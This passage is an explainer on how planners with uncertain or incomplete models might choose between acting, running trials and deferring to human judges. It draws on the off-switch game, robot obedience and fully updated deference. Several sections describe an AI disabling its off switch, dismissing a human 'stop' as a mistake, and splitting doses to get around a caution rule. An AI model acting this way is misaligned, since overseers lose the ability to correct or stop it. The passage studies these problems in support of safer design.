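Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, derive a similar rule for an agent that sees a false reward in some states, called corrupt states. If a share x of the states is corrupt, the agent should choose at random among states whose observed reward is at least 1 − √x. With x = 1%, the threshold is 0.9. If observed rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tenth of the states pass, and at most a tenth of those are corrupt. The true reward therefore averages at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

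A planner can set the size of its cautious set of models by deciding how much risk of discarding the true model it will accept. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a set that keeps every model whose current probability is above a threshold α. If α is less than δ times the true model's initial probability, the true model stays in the set forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For example, a planner that wants to be 95% sure of never discarding the true model, and thinks it initially gave that model a probability of at least 1%, should set α just below 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. This is better than picking α arbitrarily, but the 1% is still a judgement, and the calculation fails if the true model was not among the candidates.

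Estimates from past data are also least reliable for rare disasters. A quantilizer's designers could estimate k, the average hidden cost, by comparing the predicted and actual values of 200 past plans. Suppose their estimate is 1 and they set q to 0.18. If 1 plan in 1,000 also does hidden harm of 5,000, the true value of k is about 6. There is an 82% chance that none of the 200 plans did this harm. In that case, the designers would believe they had a guaranteed average value of 9, when the correct figure was about −19.

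## When doubt about the model favours holding back or asking

Most rules for a planner that doubts its model keep it closer to familiar plans. But staying with the default plan is also a choice, and any forecast of its results also comes from a model. The water company's new treatment may have effects that nobody has thought of, but so may the old one, and some of those effects may be good. Perhaps the doubts about the two plans cancel out, and the company should pick the plan with the higher score. Or perhaps the doubts are so large that it has no grounds for choosing either.

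### Unforeseen consequences

Philosophers call the second worry *cluelessness*. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves considers someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. The delay slightly changes when other people get home, and therefore which children they conceive. What those children do matters far more than one safe crossing. The theory of random walks implies that such distant effects rarely cancel out. Suppose the crossing is worth 1 and leads to 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to be worth +1 or −1. Their total is typically about 80 above or below zero, so the chance that helping turns out better than not helping is only 50.4%.

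Helping still has the higher expected value, because the later effects average zero. Greaves argues that for every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does, and that we should give both the same probability. This relies on a principle of indifference, which can contradict itself. If we know nothing about the next book someone will take from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be 1/2 if we list "red" and "not red", but 1/10 if we list ten colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false, but thinks some restricted version must be right, because medical statistics depends on similar assumptions.

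Her harder cases have reasons on both sides that are not mirror images. Charity evaluators recommend insecticide-treated bednets mainly because they prevent young children from dying of malaria. Saving those children also affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments that this is good and reasonable arguments that it is bad. Indifference doesn't tell us to weigh those arguments equally. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between the two kinds of case and considers cluelessness a bigger problem than she does.)

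Greaves considers whether a person in this position should hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one. Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is 1, and its expected effect through population is +3 under one distribution and −3 under another. The donation is then worth 4 or −2, compared with 0 for not donating. A liberal rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better under every distribution, so it allows both donating and not donating, which gives the person no guidance. A restrictive rule forbids an option if some alternative is better under any distribution, so it forbids both.

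DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, extends the problem to possibilities that nobody has conceived. He argues that the possibilities we think of are a biased sample, since a taste for action may suggest reasons to intervene and a dislike of risk may suggest reasons not to. In one example, he supposes that research on controlling AI systems could change the chance of a permanent AI takeover by anything from −2 to +1 percentage points. He made these numbers up because he thinks nobody has grounds for a narrower range. He concludes that people who want to improve the world as a whole, including its distant future, should suspend judgement about which strategy does so. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* (2026) points to the objection that treating options as incomparable conflicts with plausible principles about deferring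 to a better-informed judge.

Even if DiGiovanni is right, the water company can still choose between treatments. He accepts that people pursuing local goals can estimate likelihoods precisely enough to choose, and clearing algae within thirty days is a local goal. The company needs to know whether the new treatment's unlisted effects are likely to be worse than the default's, not how a treatment will affect the rest of history.

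### Why the doubts may not cancel

An omitted factor can lower a forecast close to 100% by more than it can raise it. Suppose the model gives the new treatment a 97% chance of success but omits a factor that is equally likely to raise or lower that chance by 20 points. A harmful factor would reduce the chance to 77%, while a helpful one could raise it only to 100%, so the average is 88.5%. If the default has succeeded in 90 of 100 past treatments, that record already reflects whatever the model omits. The default is then slightly better, even though the omitted factor is as likely to help as to harm. For a treatment with a predicted success rate of 60%, the same factor would lead to 40% or 80%, leaving the average unchanged.

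The search that produced the new plan may also have made its surprises more likely to be bad, though selection alone doesn't cause this. If the unlisted factor is a storm that could help or harm any schedule, whatever its score, the winning schedule is no more exposed to bad storms than the others, and the company has no reason to lower that schedule's score. Bad surprises become more likely when a fault helps a plan win. The fault might be an error in the plan's favour, or neglect of something the program doesn't score, such as the dam when it scored only algae. These faults are more common in plans outside the range of past experience, which a wide search tends to find.

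DiGiovanni can't tell which way people's biases point overall, because some push people towards acting and others push them against it. But when a planner picks its highest-scoring plan, the direction of at least one bias is known.

The default has two advantages over such a plan. Nobody chose it from thousands of candidates for its predicted value, and people have seen what it does. Either advantage can be missing. If an earlier search produced the default, the company should distrust its predicted value too, until the default has a record of results. Doing nothing may also be untested in a new situation. If a bloom is already twice as large as any on record, the company has never seen what happens when it leaves one that size alone.

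A good record may also be out of date. Suppose the default worked 90% of the time, but the algae are growing more tolerant of copper and the default's success rate is falling by three points a year. A new treatment with an overall confidence of 85% will be the better choice in two years. A record also covers only what people measured. Copper might have been building up in the mud throughout those 100 treatments. A neighbouring company with 400 results from the "new" treatment, including tests of the mud, would know more about that treatment than the first company knows about its default.

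### Small trials and reversible plans

The company can often test a plan on a small scale before carrying it out in full. Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −40 otherwise, and the default is worth 0. Carrying out the plan at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. If the company first tries it in a cove that holds a tenth of the water, it loses only 4 in the bad case and then stops, so the expected value rises to 9 − 0.4 = 8.6.

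That assumes the trial always reveals the bad case. If it does so only half the time, the value drops to 6.8, and if the harm appears only at full scale, the trial adds no value. A trial also takes time. If the delay lowers the value by more than 3.6, perhaps because the bloom is about to reach the town's water intake, the company should skip even a trial that always reveals the bad case.

Reversibility helps in a similar way. Suppose the company could instead pump air into the water, which is worth 7 if it works and only −1 if it doesn't, because the company can turn the pumps off. With the same probabilities, this plan is worth 6.2, compared with 5 for the copper. But a planner whose model omits the bad cases compares 7 with 10 and chooses the copper. It assigns no value to being able to undo a mistake it doesn't expect to make, or to a trial, which in its model only delays a certain success.

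Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which small steps are safe even though the robot's proxy objective omits attributes that matter. In the worst case they consider, the robot may do unlimited damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in its proxy. Turning the robot off immediately then gives the best guaranteed outcome, a gain of zero. They get a more useful result by assuming the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in its proxy.

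Suppose the proxy contains the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an efficient robot that raises this proxy also raises true utility, as long as it stays within some region around the current state. Utility keeps rising if a person can revise the proxy or stop the robot before it leaves this region, and does so at each step. The website that began with high diversity and low revenue started in such a region, so pursuing revenue and engagement was safe at first and became harmful only past the midpoint.

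The robot must therefore change the world slowly relative to how fast people react, and leave the person able to intervene. The person must also know which attributes matter most at each stage.

### Asking before acting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study when a robot would choose to leave that ability intact. The robot wants to maximize a person's utility, but is unsure how much utility U a certain action would give her. It has three options:

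- It can act at once, bypassing her, which gives her U.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait, after which she either lets it act or switches it off.
- It can switch itself off, which gives her 0.

If she always lets good actions proceed and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative. Its advantage over the better of the other two options is the smaller of

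E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0).

For the copper plan, these are 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.1 × 40 = 4, so asking is worth 9, which is 4 more than acting. In the game, the robot is uncertain about what the person wants, but the calculation is the same if she knows something about the reservoir that the robot doesn't.

Real judges make mistakes. Suppose the judge approves good plans 80% of the time and rejects bad ones 80% of the time. Asking is then worth

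0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 40 = 7.2 − 0.8 = 6.4,

which still beats the 5 for acting. The judge must be right more than 69% of the time for asking to be worthwhile.

Now suppose the planner's model omits the bad case, which is both the danger in the plan and the reason to ask about it. In this model, the judge can only block a good plan by mistake, so the planner computes 10 for acting and 0.8 × 10 = 8 for asking. It acts, and gets 5 on average when asking would have given it 6.4.

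The planner can see the value of asking without knowing what the bad case is. If it assigns an 8% probability to "something else goes wrong", with a loss of 40, and expects the judge to catch the problem 80% of the time, the expected value is 6 for acting and 6.7 for asking. Asking is better once the probability of something else going wrong exceeds about 6%.

Less extreme overconfidence has a similar effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with normally distributed beliefs about U gains less from waiting as its uncertainty shrinks. If it expects U to be 5 and the judge is perfect, the gain is 3.8 when the standard deviation of its beliefs is 15, 0.42 when it is 5, and 0.004 when it is 2. In the last case, even a tiny delay would outweigh the gain from asking.

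Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot creates the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence supports, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. A robot that is too uncertain will defer when it should act, and it loses more value this way when it has many actions to choose from. Sometimes even a well-designed machine shouldn't defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

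A competent adult can be a poor judge too if she has the same blind spot as the planner. Suppose an engineer approves 80% of good copper plans but rejects only 10% of bad ones, because she has never thought about trout either. Asking her is worth 7.2 − 3.6 = 3.6, which is less than the value of acting without her. An angler who knows less about copper might be a better judge.

### When the planner misunderstands its judge

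So far, the judge has had a veto, but the robot in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) can disobey. It uses a person's orders to work out what she wants, and then does whatever it thinks would serve her best. The paper shows that if the robot's model of her is correct, it never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and it does better if she sometimes makes mistakes. As it learns more, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

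Their result reverses the usual worry about disobedience, but it depends on the robot's list of things the person might care about. Suppose a program's model allows an engineer only two goals, killing more algae or killing fewer, and assumes that each step up in dose kills the same additional amount. She orders a medium dose because a high one would kill the trout. Neither goal makes a medium dose the best choice, since the high dose kills the most algae and the low dose the fewest. The program therefore treats her order as a mistake and gives the high dose.

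In general, Milli and colleagues find that a robot is less obedient than it should be when its list of what a person might care about leaves something out, and it may do worse than a robot that always obeys. A robot whose list includes irrelevant items is more obedient, and still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a list that is too long rather than too short.

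They also offer a way to detect missing items. If the robot adopts whichever goal best explains the orders so far, it should nearly always obey the first order, because a single order usually fits some goal. If it would disobey the first order, its list is probably incomplete, and it should be more obedient until it has a better one. In the example, the medium dose is evidence that the engineer cares about something the program has left out. This test won't catch every omission. If the engineer had ordered a high dose because she too had forgotten the trout, her order would fit the list.

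Ryan Carey made a related criticism of the off-switch argument in 2018. He gave examples in which a robot has no reason to obey a shutdown command because a programmer made an error in specifying its possible goals. He argued that obedience should depend on weaker assumptions, such as that one small component, which people have checked, is correct.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raises another problem, which he calls *fully updated deference*. A planner that asks only because it is uncertain will stop asking when it thinks it has nothing left to learn. Suppose the planner at the reservoir gives the bad case a probability of 10% and asks the judge. It then studies decades of records and lowers the probability to 1%. It now calculates that acting is worth 9.5 and asking 7.8, so it acts. If the records are informative, it is right to act. But if nobody recorded the fish, the planner can't learn of the danger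 from the records, and it has become certain for the same reason that the program with no true hypothesis became certain of 0.4. When the judge shouts "stop", the planner will treat this as one of her mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize part of this problem. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the judge's decision. They note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

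A planner that really does know better should stop deferring, as the car should with the toddler. But a planner with a false model reaches the same conclusion by the same reasoning, so its confidence doesn't show whether its model is right. Milli and colleagues accept both points. In the long term they want robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but they think today's robots should err on the side of obedience, because their models of people are almost certainly wrong.

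### Rules that don't depend on the planner's confidence

This problem is the main argument for fixed rules of caution, such as "run a small trial first" or "ask before doing anything that can't be undone", which the planner follows even when it calculates that it has nothing to gain. Following such a rule is wasteful whenever the model is right, so whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong.

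Suppose all of a planner's plans look certain to be worth 10. Some are, but the others have a 10% chance of losing 40 that the planner's model leaves out. The planner can't tell which are which.

| Rule | Cost for a plan with no bad case | Gain for a plan with an omitted bad case | Share of plans with an omitted bad case above which the rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a judge who is right 80% of the time | 2 | 1.4 | 59% |
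| Ask a judge who is right 95% of the time | 0.5 | 3.35 | 13% |
| Run a reliable trial at one-tenth scale, at a cost of 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 14% |

A rule that sends every plan to a mediocre judge is therefore hard to justify at these stakes. If the possible loss is 400 instead of 40, asking the same judge gains 30.2 for each plan with an omitted bad case, and the rule is worthwhile if more than about 6% of plans have one. The company must estimate that share from its record of past surprises, because the planner would calculate it as zero. Strict rules make more sense for plans that could do great or irreversible harm, and looser ones for everything else.

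A planner that searches hard can also find ways around a rule. If it must ask before using a dose above 1, it may schedule two doses of 0.9 an hour apart. If it must ask before doing anything irreversible, its model may predict that the copper will wash out by spring, so it won't ask. The company can make the rule harder to avoid by basing it on something people can check without the planner's model, such as the total copper that leaves the storeroom in a month. Such a rule will sometimes stop a good plan and will miss harm unrelated to copper, but it doesn't require the planner to notice that its model is wrong.
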